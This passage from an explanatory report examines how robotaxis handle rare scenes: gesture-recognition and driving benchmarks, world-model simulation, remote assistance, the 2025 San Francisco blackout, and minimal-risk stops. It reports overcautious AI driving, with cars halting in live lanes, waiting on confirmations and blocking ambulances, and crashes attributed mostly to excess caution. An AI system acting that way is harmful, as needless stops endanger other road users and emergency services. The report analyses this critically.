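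| Best accuracy | 87%, or 78% in the street | 87% | 93% |

The 87% score from Mahdi and colleagues is weaker evidence than the other 87% score. They do not explain how they separated test clips from training clips, and if the same pedestrians appeared in both sets, the software may do worse with new pedestrians. Their percentages fit a test set of 54 clips, 47 of them classified correctly, and with so few clips the true accuracy could plausibly be between 76% and 94%. Adding movement raised the share of "stop" gestures that the software recognised from 59% to 71%, which would be a rise from 10 to 12 clips out of 17. Each clip showed one pedestrian and only the frames that contained the gesture, so the task was easier than in traffic, where a car must also find the pedestrian and detect when the gesture happens.

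*RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes a test closer to real driving. The recogniser works on continuous video and uses only the latest 32 frames, or about two seconds. It reached 93.3% accuracy, against 56.6% for a program that always answers "inactive". When an officer changed gesture, it gave the right command within 2.7 seconds in 98.8% of cases, so many of its errors were probably brief.

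"Stop" was the hardest class for the recogniser, which found 91% of the stop signals and labelled nearly all the rest "inactive". Li and colleagues had trained it with an extra penalty for mistaking "stop" for a signal to move, and they consider "inactive" the less dangerous error. But if the planner treats "inactive" as no instruction from the officer, it will go back to following the traffic light, and the car will drive on at a green light despite the signal to stop.

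The recogniser can also withhold a result when its confidence is low. Limiting it to the 90% of cases with the highest confidence cut its error rate from 6.7% to 3.2%. The car would then need a plan for the remaining 10%, such as waiting, creeping forward or requesting remote assistance.

### Vision-language models and gestures

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video with text as input and produces text. Because it is trained on a vast range of material, it might correctly interpret an improvised gesture that no traffic dataset contains. In an informal trial reported in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of a girl crossing in front of a car with her arms at her sides, and it described her as raising one arm.

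The researchers made two datasets for the main study. The first has eight videos of one actor, who stands one or two metres from the camera against a white wall and gives signals such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow". The second has 18 videos of police directing real traffic, recorded from a Tesla during a bicycle race. They published the race videos without labels and did not use them for scoring, so all the results come from the videos of the actor.

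They tested three models small enough to run on a single computer: VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2. They scored the models in three ways:

- Description: the model describes the gesture, and software measures how close the meaning is to a reference description. A good paraphrase scores about 0.8.
- Classification: the model picks one of nine classes.
- Re-enactment: a person hears the description and acts it out, and software measures how far the joints are from those in the original video.

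| | People | VideoLLaMA3 | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Classification, accuracy | 72% | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Classification, F1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Re-enactment error (lower is better) | about 300 | about 400 | about 400 | about 600 |

(F1 combines how many examples of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class.)

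The classification results are the clearest. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of 62 segments and was right a third of the time, about as often as it would have been without the video. VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail", meaning the actor wanted a taxi, for 53 of the 62. The test was also hard for people, since each segment had only eight frames, about a quarter of a second of video. Descriptions by licensed drivers led to the right class only 72% of the time. The description scores differ little between people and models, and the re-enactment errors come from a single video, so neither adds much evidence.

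A later test points to a different weakness in such models, which is choosing how to respond to a hand sign they have recognized. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, August 2026) paired photographs of six hand signs with eight written settings, such as a factory floor or a lane with moving traffic. Each of five models had to name the sign and choose one of five responses: stop at once, slow down or pay attention, get help, do nothing, or check with a human. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the signs correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Always giving the most common response for each setting, without using the photograph, scores 58.3%.

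When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o in words which sign the person was making, it chose the correct response only 56.2% of the time. Its errors came mostly from misjudging how to respond to the sign rather than failing to recognise it, so more pictures of hands would not have helped much. Four of the five models almost never chose to check with a human, though that was the right response in a quarter of cases. A car using one of those four models would rarely ask for help when it needed to.

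The researchers and three colleagues decided by consensus which responses counted as correct, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they treated a thumbs-up in a lane with moving traffic as a reason to slow down. They tested no people for comparison, and they used still photographs, which cannot show the motion of a wave.

No published study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 on traffic gestures. The GPT-4o version in the August test dates from August 2024, and VLMs have improved a great deal since then. The 2025 finding therefore holds for the models tested, but it is poor evidence about the best current ones. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (Greer, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) concludes that VLMs cannot yet interpret traffic gestures reliably enough from vision alone, but it bases this on the same two datasets.

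### What a gesture test leaves out

An officer's signal can mean different things to different drivers. Wiederer and colleagues therefore labelled each recording separately for every car at the junction, so the same pose could be "stop" for one car and "go" for another. This turned 250 recordings into 550 labelled views. Later researchers have mostly given each clip a single label instead. Greer and colleagues suggest that microphones could help, because a whistle can draw a driver's attention to the officer and link the gesture to that driver's car.

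None of these tests requires the software to decide whether the person has authority to direct traffic. The pedestrians, actors and officers appear in separate datasets, so a recogniser never has to distinguish a police officer from a man waving to a friend. The tests also don't include gestures that conflict with a sign or signal, as when a construction worker in January 2025 beckoned a Waymo forward while holding a stop sign towards it.

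The person also stays in view throughout these tests. Li and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when the person is hidden, by deleting or blurring some of the keypoints, but they never hid the officer completely. A car whose recogniser scored 100% on all of these tests could still repeat the crash of May 2026, in which a Waymo stopped for an officer and moved off once traffic had hidden him.

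These omissions matter because a car has to get every step right, from noticing the person to remembering the instruction. If there were five steps and the car got each one right 93.3% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only about 71% of the time.

### A score for "none of these"

Unfamiliar objects cause a similar problem, because a detector trained on a fixed list of classes has to choose from that list. It first gives each class a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual conversion, called softmax, depends only on the differences between the scores. The figures here are invented:

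| Object | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Cyclist | Probability of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a coat | 12 | 8 | 8 | 96% |
| A delivery robot | 4 | 0 | 0 | 96% |

The detector's confidence appears equal for both, but the robot's highest raw score is only 4, so it doesn't closely resemble any of the classes. The lower the highest raw score, the more likely the object is to be unfamiliar, and developers can use this to flag objects that fit none of the classes. They can also measure how far an object lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or paste strange objects into training pictures and train the network to flag them. Lidar offers a simpler check, since anything that rises above the road surface is an obstacle, whatever its class.

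The developer then has to choose a threshold above which the system treats an object as unfamiliar. In this invented example, a detector meets 100,000 objects, 100 of which belong to no class it knows:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar objects missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 20 | 999 | 7% |
| High | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Even the high threshold produces two false alarms for every correct one, because ordinary objects are so much more common. The best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The low threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the medium one if it is as bad as 100, and the high one if it is as bad as 10. A car that only eases off the accelerator at each alarm can use a low threshold, but a car that brakes hard each time would soon be hit from behind.

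Public benchmarks for road anomalies, such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, measure this trade-off on photographs of streets containing unexpected objects. One common measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. If each object in the example above were a pixel, this rate would be 5%. Counting pixels gives a large object nearby far more weight than a small one in the distance, so SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects.

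A car that scores high on such a benchmark can flag a delivery robot as unfamiliar, but it must still predict how the robot will move. In the West Hollywood collision, the Waymo had already detected the robot. Flagging an object as unfamiliar helps if the planner then allows for more possible movements and slows the car down. It probably would not have helped the two Waymos that hit a pickup being towed backwards, because a pickup is a familiar object and only its direction of travel was unusual.

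### Benchmarks of rare driving scenes

Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published *WOD-E2E*, a dataset for testing driving decisions. It contains 4,021 segments of real driving, each up to 20 seconds long, with video from eight cameras. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of recordings, software picked out the 0.1% that matched its criteria for unusual scenes, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The resulting scenes make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving and include road closures, uniformed people directing traffic, animals, flooded roads and emergency vehicles blocking the way.

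A model receives the video up to a critical moment, along with the car's recent movement and a simple route command, and has to plan the next five seconds. Several plans may be reasonable, so human raters have graded three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model whose path stays close to one of these gets that path's grade. Outside a set tolerance, the score falls quickly:

score = grade × 0.1^(excess / tolerance)

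where the excess is the distance by which the path misses the tolerance. At 40 km/h or more, the tolerance is 1 metre sideways after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. A path that is 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect one after three seconds scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. If it is back within the tolerance after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is about 8.2. No scene can score below 4.

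The best published results are close to that figure. The highest score Xu and colleagues report from their 2025 competition is 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) raised the record to 8.079 in May, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) raised it to 8.135 in October. Both use vision-language-action models, which can reason in words before they output a path. The October system adjusts how strongly that reasoning influences the path. Models do worse on a hand-picked group of especially difficult scenes. The smaller *DriveMA* model scored 7.251 on those, compared with 8.060 overall.

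It is hard to tell from a score of 8.135 how safe a model is. A model that made a small error in every scene could get that score, but so could a dangerous one that drove perfectly in 69% of scenes and got the minimum of 4 in the other 31%. A path that stops too early can also get the same minimum score as one that runs over a flagger. People who direct traffic are only part of the construction category, so even a separate score for that category would not show how well a model obeys them.

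The route command may also make some scenes too easy, because the researchers derived it from the route the recorded car took over the following ten seconds. If the original driver turned left to avoid a closed road, the model receives a command to go left. A robotaxi in the same place might have a planned route that goes straight on, and it would have to detect the closure itself.

These are also open-loop tests, in which the model outputs a plan that is never carried out. They therefore cannot show how a car that hesitates in front of a flagger might confuse her and make the next few seconds harder. In a closed-loop test, the software drives in a simulator, and its mistakes affect what happens next. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test that *GGDriver* (2026) uses alongside Waymo's dataset, has 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA. Its results carry over to real roads only if the simulated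 streets and people look and behave enough like real ones.

### Simulation with generated worlds

A generative world model is a neural network that has learned, largely from video, how scenes look and change. An engineer starts it with a recording or a written description. The model generates sensor data, the driving software chooses an action in response, and the model then generates what the sensors would record a moment later. This repeats until the scene ends, so the software's choices affect what happens in the rest of the scene.

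In February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a world model based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It generates lidar data as well as camera images. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a Tyrannosaurus costume and a lorry that faces the wrong way and blocks the road. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- They can change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.
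- They can change the layout of the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with the lidar data that a Waymo would have recorded there.

Such a simulator could fill several of the gaps in the gesture tests. An engineer could place an officer at a junction, give the car a green light and send a lorry between them. The test would be useless if the officer reappeared in a different place or with the wrong arm raised, so the world model has to keep him consistent while he is out of view. Earlier world models lost track of out-of-view objects almost at once, but Genie 3 can reproduce an object's appearance when the camera turns back to it, according to *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*.

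One objection is that a simulator contains only what someone thought to request. With five details and ten options for each, engineers can generate 100,000 versions of a police roadblock. But if they don't include tape tied to a patrol car's bumper among the details, no version will show the tape falling to the ground, as Waymo says it did in Phoenix. Waymo's dataset of rare scenes has a milder form of the same problem, because the researchers had to decide in advance what to search for.

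Engineers can partly avoid having to imagine every rare scene themselves. Dashcam videos from other drivers contain events that no engineer imagined, and a world model can generate variations of them. Software can also change scenes at random and keep the versions in which the car fails. A world model trained on a huge range of video may add details that nobody requested, though it may get them wrong. For example, it is hard to check whether a simulated elephant reflects lidar pulses realistically or moves as a frightened elephant would.

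A simulation also does not guarantee that the car will behave well in reality. One of the scenes in Waymo's February announcement is a flooded residential street with floating furniture. In April, one of its robotaxis detected water on a road in San Antonio and drove into it. The company may never have tested its driving software on that kind of road, or it may have done so and accepted the result. The announcement gives no pass rates and no comparison between simulated and real performance, so outsiders cannot tell how much the simulations improve the cars.

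### Why no public benchmark tests the cars themselves

None of the benchmark scores above comes from a robotaxi. Even the Waymo researchers used a simplified model as the baseline for their own dataset. They adapted it from Google's general-purpose Gemini Flash, did not train it on Waymo's internal driving data, and gave it images from only a single moment. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, which the dataset does not include. A benchmark score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well Waymo's cars drive in rare scenes.

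An outsider could not easily run a deployed car's software on a public benchmark. The software needs data from a particular set of sensors, in the right format and with a matching map, and only the operator can provide all of these. Operators could run the test themselves and publish the scores, but they have little reason to. Competitors would learn about their weaknesses, and lawyers for injured people could quote the results in court. A score would also go out of date with the next software release.

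Physical tests would avoid the problem of formats. Safety organisations already buy ordinary cars and drive them at dummies on closed tracks, but Waymo's cars are not for sale. A tester could hail one but could not lawfully stand in the road and direct it with a paddle. Wiederer and colleagues had to use coloured discs in a closed area because they were not allowed to stage their scenes in real traffic. For now, an independent test needs the operator's cooperation or an order from a regulator. California's DMV could require one, since Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. The test would be most informative if the department chose the scenes without telling Waymo beforehand.

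## What operators do when the car cannot cope

A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can ask a remote worker for advice, and some companies let that worker drive it. It can also stop and wait. If it stops in the way, a roadside crew, a tow truck or a police officer may have to move it. Operators also keep their cars off certain roads or out of bad weather to avoid such situations. These measures mostly work when one car needs help, but they are less dependable when many need it at once.

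### One request, step by step

Most of the public detail about remote help comes from Waymo's blog and from letters that seven companies sent in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told him that its staff may advise a lorry but cannot drive it. Waymo described its own staff in much the same way. The example in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) is a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones. Combined with the details in Waymo's letter to Markey, a request goes roughly like this:

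1. The car detects the cones but is unsure which lane they close, so it sends a question. It keeps control and keeps looking for an answer itself.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent who has certification for that type of request.
3. The agent watches live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what happened earlier.
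4. The agent answers. The answer may be as simple as which lane is closed. The agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.
5. The car checks the answer against its sensors and follows it, delays or refuses. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

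Waymo told Markey that its agents answer a car's request for help in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most requests itself before an agent replies. If the car still can't proceed, Waymo sends a roadside crew.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. An American team handles the harder work, such as collisions, talks with police and towing.

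All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff help the cars, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing sets only a loose limit on that rate, and its figures would fit cars that depend heavily on people or cars that hardly need them. Its cars were driving about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If all 70 agents each answered one request a minute without a pause, the cars would get an answer every 5.7 miles, compared with every 113 miles if the agents were busy 5% of the time.

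Markey's office also objects to the delay on the connection. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for the Philippines. When a stationary car needs help with cones, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters, because the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene. The delay would matter if agents had to help avoid a collision, but Waymo leaves that entirely to the car.

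### When the advice is wrong

The companies' main safeguard is that the car can reject bad advice. This safeguard failed in January 2026, when a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop arm out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information, according to Markey's office, which cited a National Transportation Safety Board investigation.

A car can check a path that an agent suggests quite well, since its sensors will detect a cyclist in the way. It has much more trouble checking the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. Suppose a car estimates a 60% chance that a bus's stop arm is out, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the agent answers that the arm is folded in, the chance that it is out falls to about 7%. A car that weighs the evidence sensibly may then go, and in that 7% of cases it will be wrong. Designers could make the car wait whenever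 its initial estimate is that high, but then there would be little point in asking.

So the safeguard is weakest for the questions on which cars most need human help. This also makes it harder for outsiders to explain the school-bus violations. When a car drove past a bus, its software may have had flawed priorities, as in Waymo's 2025 recall, or a human may have given it a bad answer.

### Remote driving at Tesla and Baidu

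Remote driving gives a distant human direct control of steering and speed. Tesla describes it in its letter as a last resort. Staff first try advice or small commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a new waypoint or a reboot. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a field crew.

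The speed limit makes sense because delay matters far more when a person drives the car remotely than when they only give it advice. Suppose video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the driver, the driver takes one second to react, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to return. The car would travel 6.3 metres before it began to brake at 10 mph, and 25 metres at 40 mph.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
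| Remote staff may | Answer questions, choose lanes, suggest paths | Do the same, nudge the car, and drive it as a last resort | Assess the scene, suggest paths |
| Top speed under remote driving | No remote driving | 10 mph | No remote driving |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Austin, Palo Alto | Several US centres |
| Number on duty | About 70 in February 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
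| One-way delay | 150 or 250 ms (median) | Not disclosed | 333 ms (worst case) |

Zoox works much as Waymo does. Its "tacticians" monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it, and the car decides how to use that guidance. If there are likely to be more requests than staff can handle, Zoox says it brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or takes cars out of service.

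Baidu's Apollo Go and its Chinese competitor WeRide go further and use actual teleoperation, or remote driving, according to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that broadly defends remote assistance. It is much less clear when Baidu's staff may take over, and how fast they may then drive, than it is for Tesla's.

Even Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained human agent can prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the adjacent shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, but the agent would decide when the car moves and roughly where.

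### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that they could go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that such a car waits until an agent has dealt with its request.

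When a traffic light was out, the agent's "advice" was in effect permission to proceed. When the agents fell behind on requests, cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of the junction and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's filing and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, give this sequence:

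| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
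| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of problems to the city reach their peak |

Waymo blames the surge in requests, and the timing broadly supports this. But the surge does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two hours earlier. The peak in reports after 5:55 also shows that a suspension stops new rides but does not free the cars already stuck.

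Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly describes the stops as more than 1,500 cars.) Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. If every stop had happened at a dark signal, and no crossing had involved more than one, up to 23% of the crossings would have included a wait of at least two minutes. The true share was lower, because the count also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. But the figures don't distinguish a two-minute stop from a 40-minute one, and the length of a stop matters most when the car is blocking an ambulance.

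The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency considers this a large undercount because its staff were too busy to write reports.

### Why the backlog grew

Suppose a company has 20 remote agents who each clear one request a minute, and requests normally arrive at 15 a minute. (These numbers are invented.) A quarter of the agents' time is free. With random arrivals and handling times, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about two seconds. At 40 requests a minute, the agents still clear only 20, and the backlog grows by 20 every minute:

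| Length of the surge | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the backlog afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |

The times in the last column are long because the agents reduce the backlog by only five requests a minute once arrivals return to 15 a minute. A ten-minute surge therefore causes delays for 50 minutes.

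Staffing based on average demand can fall short when many cars have a reason to request help at the same time. Suppose 3,000 cars each request help once every 200 minutes, independently of one another. They send 15 requests a minute on average, so 20 agents would seem ample to a manager who looked only at averages. A minute with 40 or more requests would occur about once in 29 years. But if a blackout makes 800 of the cars request help, even if each does so only once every 28 minutes, and the rest carry on as before, the total reaches 40 a minute and stays there.

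A larger fleet doesn't solve this. When requests are independent, their random ups and downs partly cancel out, so a large pool of agents needs proportionately less spare capacity than a small one. But a shared cause increases requests across the fleet at the same time. The company could keep 45 agents on duty for a surge that might come once a year, but most of them would be idle the rest of the year.

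The real queue was probably worse than in this model, because stopped cars hold up others, which may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. If one Waymo has five others stuck behind it, an answer to the first may free all six, while answers to the other five achieve nothing. A system that takes requests in the order they arrive would not account for this.

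Smith also said the cars might have lost their mobile connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout disrupted mobile networks, but Waymo has blamed only the backlog.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has made two main technical changes to handle the surge. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so they can act before a backlog builds up. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example above, the second change would help more. If it cut requests from the 800 affected cars by 80%, total requests would fall from 40 a minute to about 17, and the original 20 agents could cope.

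The company also told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. It had set up a form of triage as well, according to the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026). It would not say how many staff it had added or how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo introduced confirmation requests early on out of caution, and some presumably prevented mistakes. With fewer requests, cars will cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively and block fewer streets, but they may misjudge a few more gaps in traffic. Waymo has published no figures showing how it weighed these effects.

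Fixing how the cars handle dark traffic signals also does little about the next problem that stops many of them at once. During holiday gridlock in July 2026, idling Waymos in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). Faster answers from remote staff could not have moved a car with a flat battery. In November, several more stalled when heavy rain flooded the city's streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

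### When stopping is the danger

A stop is the usual minimal risk condition, but whether it reduces risk depends on where the car stops, for how long and what is around or underneath it.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up beneath it. It then pulled over as a safety measure, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and was designed to move out of traffic after one. Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging at first, which damaged trust in the company. Regulators took away its permits, and the company eventually closed.

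After a car hits someone, neither "pull over" nor "stay put" is a safe rule if the car has not located the injured person. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo while it was moving. The car braked, ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their software more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise. A remote human who could talk to people at the scene would have a better chance of finding out where the injured person is.

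The stop on US 101 endangered people in other vehicles. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto the highway just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV came off the ramp, tried to pass the Waymo and collided with a pickup in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) to the road below. Two of the pickup's passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

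Thirty metres is too short a stopping distance for a driver who leaves the ramp at 45 mph and only then notices the stopped car. If she takes one second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road, she needs about 60 metres to stop, so she can avoid the car only by changing lanes.

The danger also grows with time:

risk of stopping = chance of a crash per minute × minutes until the car moves

Suppose a car stopped in that lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash each minute, while driving a mile to the next exit has a 1 in 10,000 chance, even with software not approved for freeways. A stop of two minutes and 18 seconds is then 23 times as dangerous as driving on. On a quiet side street, stopping would probably be safer. The formula also shows why a remote agent's response time can affect safety even if the car does all its own driving, since a delay of minutes adds risk in a way that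 a delay of milliseconds does not. Waymo's 2 mph tool would not have helped here, because there was no shoulder to creep onto.

Understanding AI's reporters reviewed the 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The reporters conclude that when Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, the mistake was almost always too much caution. The cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 were not too cautious, but the sample could not include those errors because it covered only crashes and Waymo reported no collisions from them.

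### Two proposals for a better fallback

*When Stopping Fails*, the 2026 survey by Tandon and colleagues, recommends that developers add ways for people to influence the car before it falls back on a stop. There are three parts:

- Perception: the car estimates what a gesture means and, separately, whether the person has the authority to make it.
- Planning: the car turns a spoken instruction such as "pull over at the kerb" into a path, after checking that the path is feasible, lawful and safe. It also uses public data on roadworks.
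- Control: remote staff guide the car or, if necessary, drive it.

The second part would help most at emergency scenes, where a firefighter could tell a car to back up. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested such language systems mainly in simulation or under restricted conditions, that instructions can be incomplete or contradictory, and that many places publish no roadworks data. They have not built or tested the combined system. It would not have helped on US 101, where nobody was by the road to give instructions.

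Smith instead wants to change the definition of a minimal risk condition. He has argued for four years that the SAE's J3016 standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. A car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, would not meet that minimum. He says such a car arguably belongs at Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, not Level 4. This would give companies a reason to design better stops, because a driverless service depends on Level 4. But a stricter definition doesn't help where the road has no shoulder. The car on US 101 needed permission to drive on to the next exit, outside its operational design domain, and some evidence that it could do so safely.

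### Police and firefighters as roadside assistance

When remote help fails, police officers or firefighters are often the people nearest to the car. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stuck car with hand signals. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive the car away. Each step takes a crew member away from the emergency.

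Telephone support lines run out of capacity at the same time as remote assistance. During the power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also answering about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The city had been warned of the problem by an emergency operation in June 2025, when its dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo without an effective response until the mayor texted the company.

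The line can work well for a single car, as it did when a Waymo got stuck at a crash scene in Phoenix in November 2026. Other cases took longer. In August 2025, a roadside fire slowed traffic on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, and a Waymo could not get through even with remote help. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian report that counts at least six such rescues within a few months. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, forcing it to reverse and take another street. A police officer eventually drove the car away, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports.

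Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told the hearing the next day that her colleagues were becoming a "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replied, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, that responders had asked to be able to move its vehicles and that it does not want this to be the normal solution. The two accounts can both be true, since an officer would rather move a car than wait for a tow truck but would prefer that the car not be there.

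Waymo's own crews and tow trucks did most of the retrieval work in the blackout. The company knew of 62 retrievals by its crews and tow trucks and two by first responders, while the city has records of at least four by first responders. Even the city's figure is small compared with the 1,593 stops. The burden on the city was mainly delay and time on the phone, for which Waymo does not pay. Smith describes this as a subsidy from cities to the industry. A state law, AB 1777, required operators to provide, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. That would fix the wait if the line has enough staff on the worst day of the year, but the person who answers must still be able to move the car.

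### Keeping the cars away from trouble

An operator can also narrow its cars' operational design domain. When California first let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, it allowed them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. Days after the power cut, Waymo paused rides in the Bay Area because of a flash flood warning, according to Particle News. In 2026, Waymo again limited where its cars could drive, this time because of flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

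Operators can impose a restriction within hours or days, while new software can take months to write, test and install. A restriction also works when the operator does not fully understand the fault. If cars misread freeway roadworks for an unknown reason, keeping the fleet off freeways will keep them out of those roadworks. However, restrictions make the service worse, and the cars gain no driverless experience in the conditions they avoid.

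The boundary has to be in the right place, and the car has to obey it. The Waymo on US 101 crossed its boundary by mistake and then stopped because it was outside its permitted area. In March 2026, roadworks brought a Waymo in Miami to the edge of its permitted area. A passenger said it braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp, where it stayed for 45 minutes until a tow truck arrived. A human taxi driver whose licence ended at a city limit would have driven on a few hundred metres and turned round. Developers could add a margin beyond the boundary where the car may drive only to leave safely.

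A sudden restriction also causes problems for many cars at once, because every car in the area has to find somewhere to stop. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to park and then returned them to depots in waves. This was sensible, because hundreds of cars setting off at once would have added to the jams.

Cities want to draw some of these boundaries themselves. San Francisco sends the companies "avoid the area" messages about fires and other emergencies. On the evening of the blackout, it sent two about a fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but by 5:43 a Waymo was fully blocking the avenue nearby. City departments have asked Waymo to feed such messages directly into its software, but at the March hearing its representative would not commit to that. A direct feed would fix the problem if the messages did not reach the cars in time, but this car may already have been stuck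 when the first one went out.

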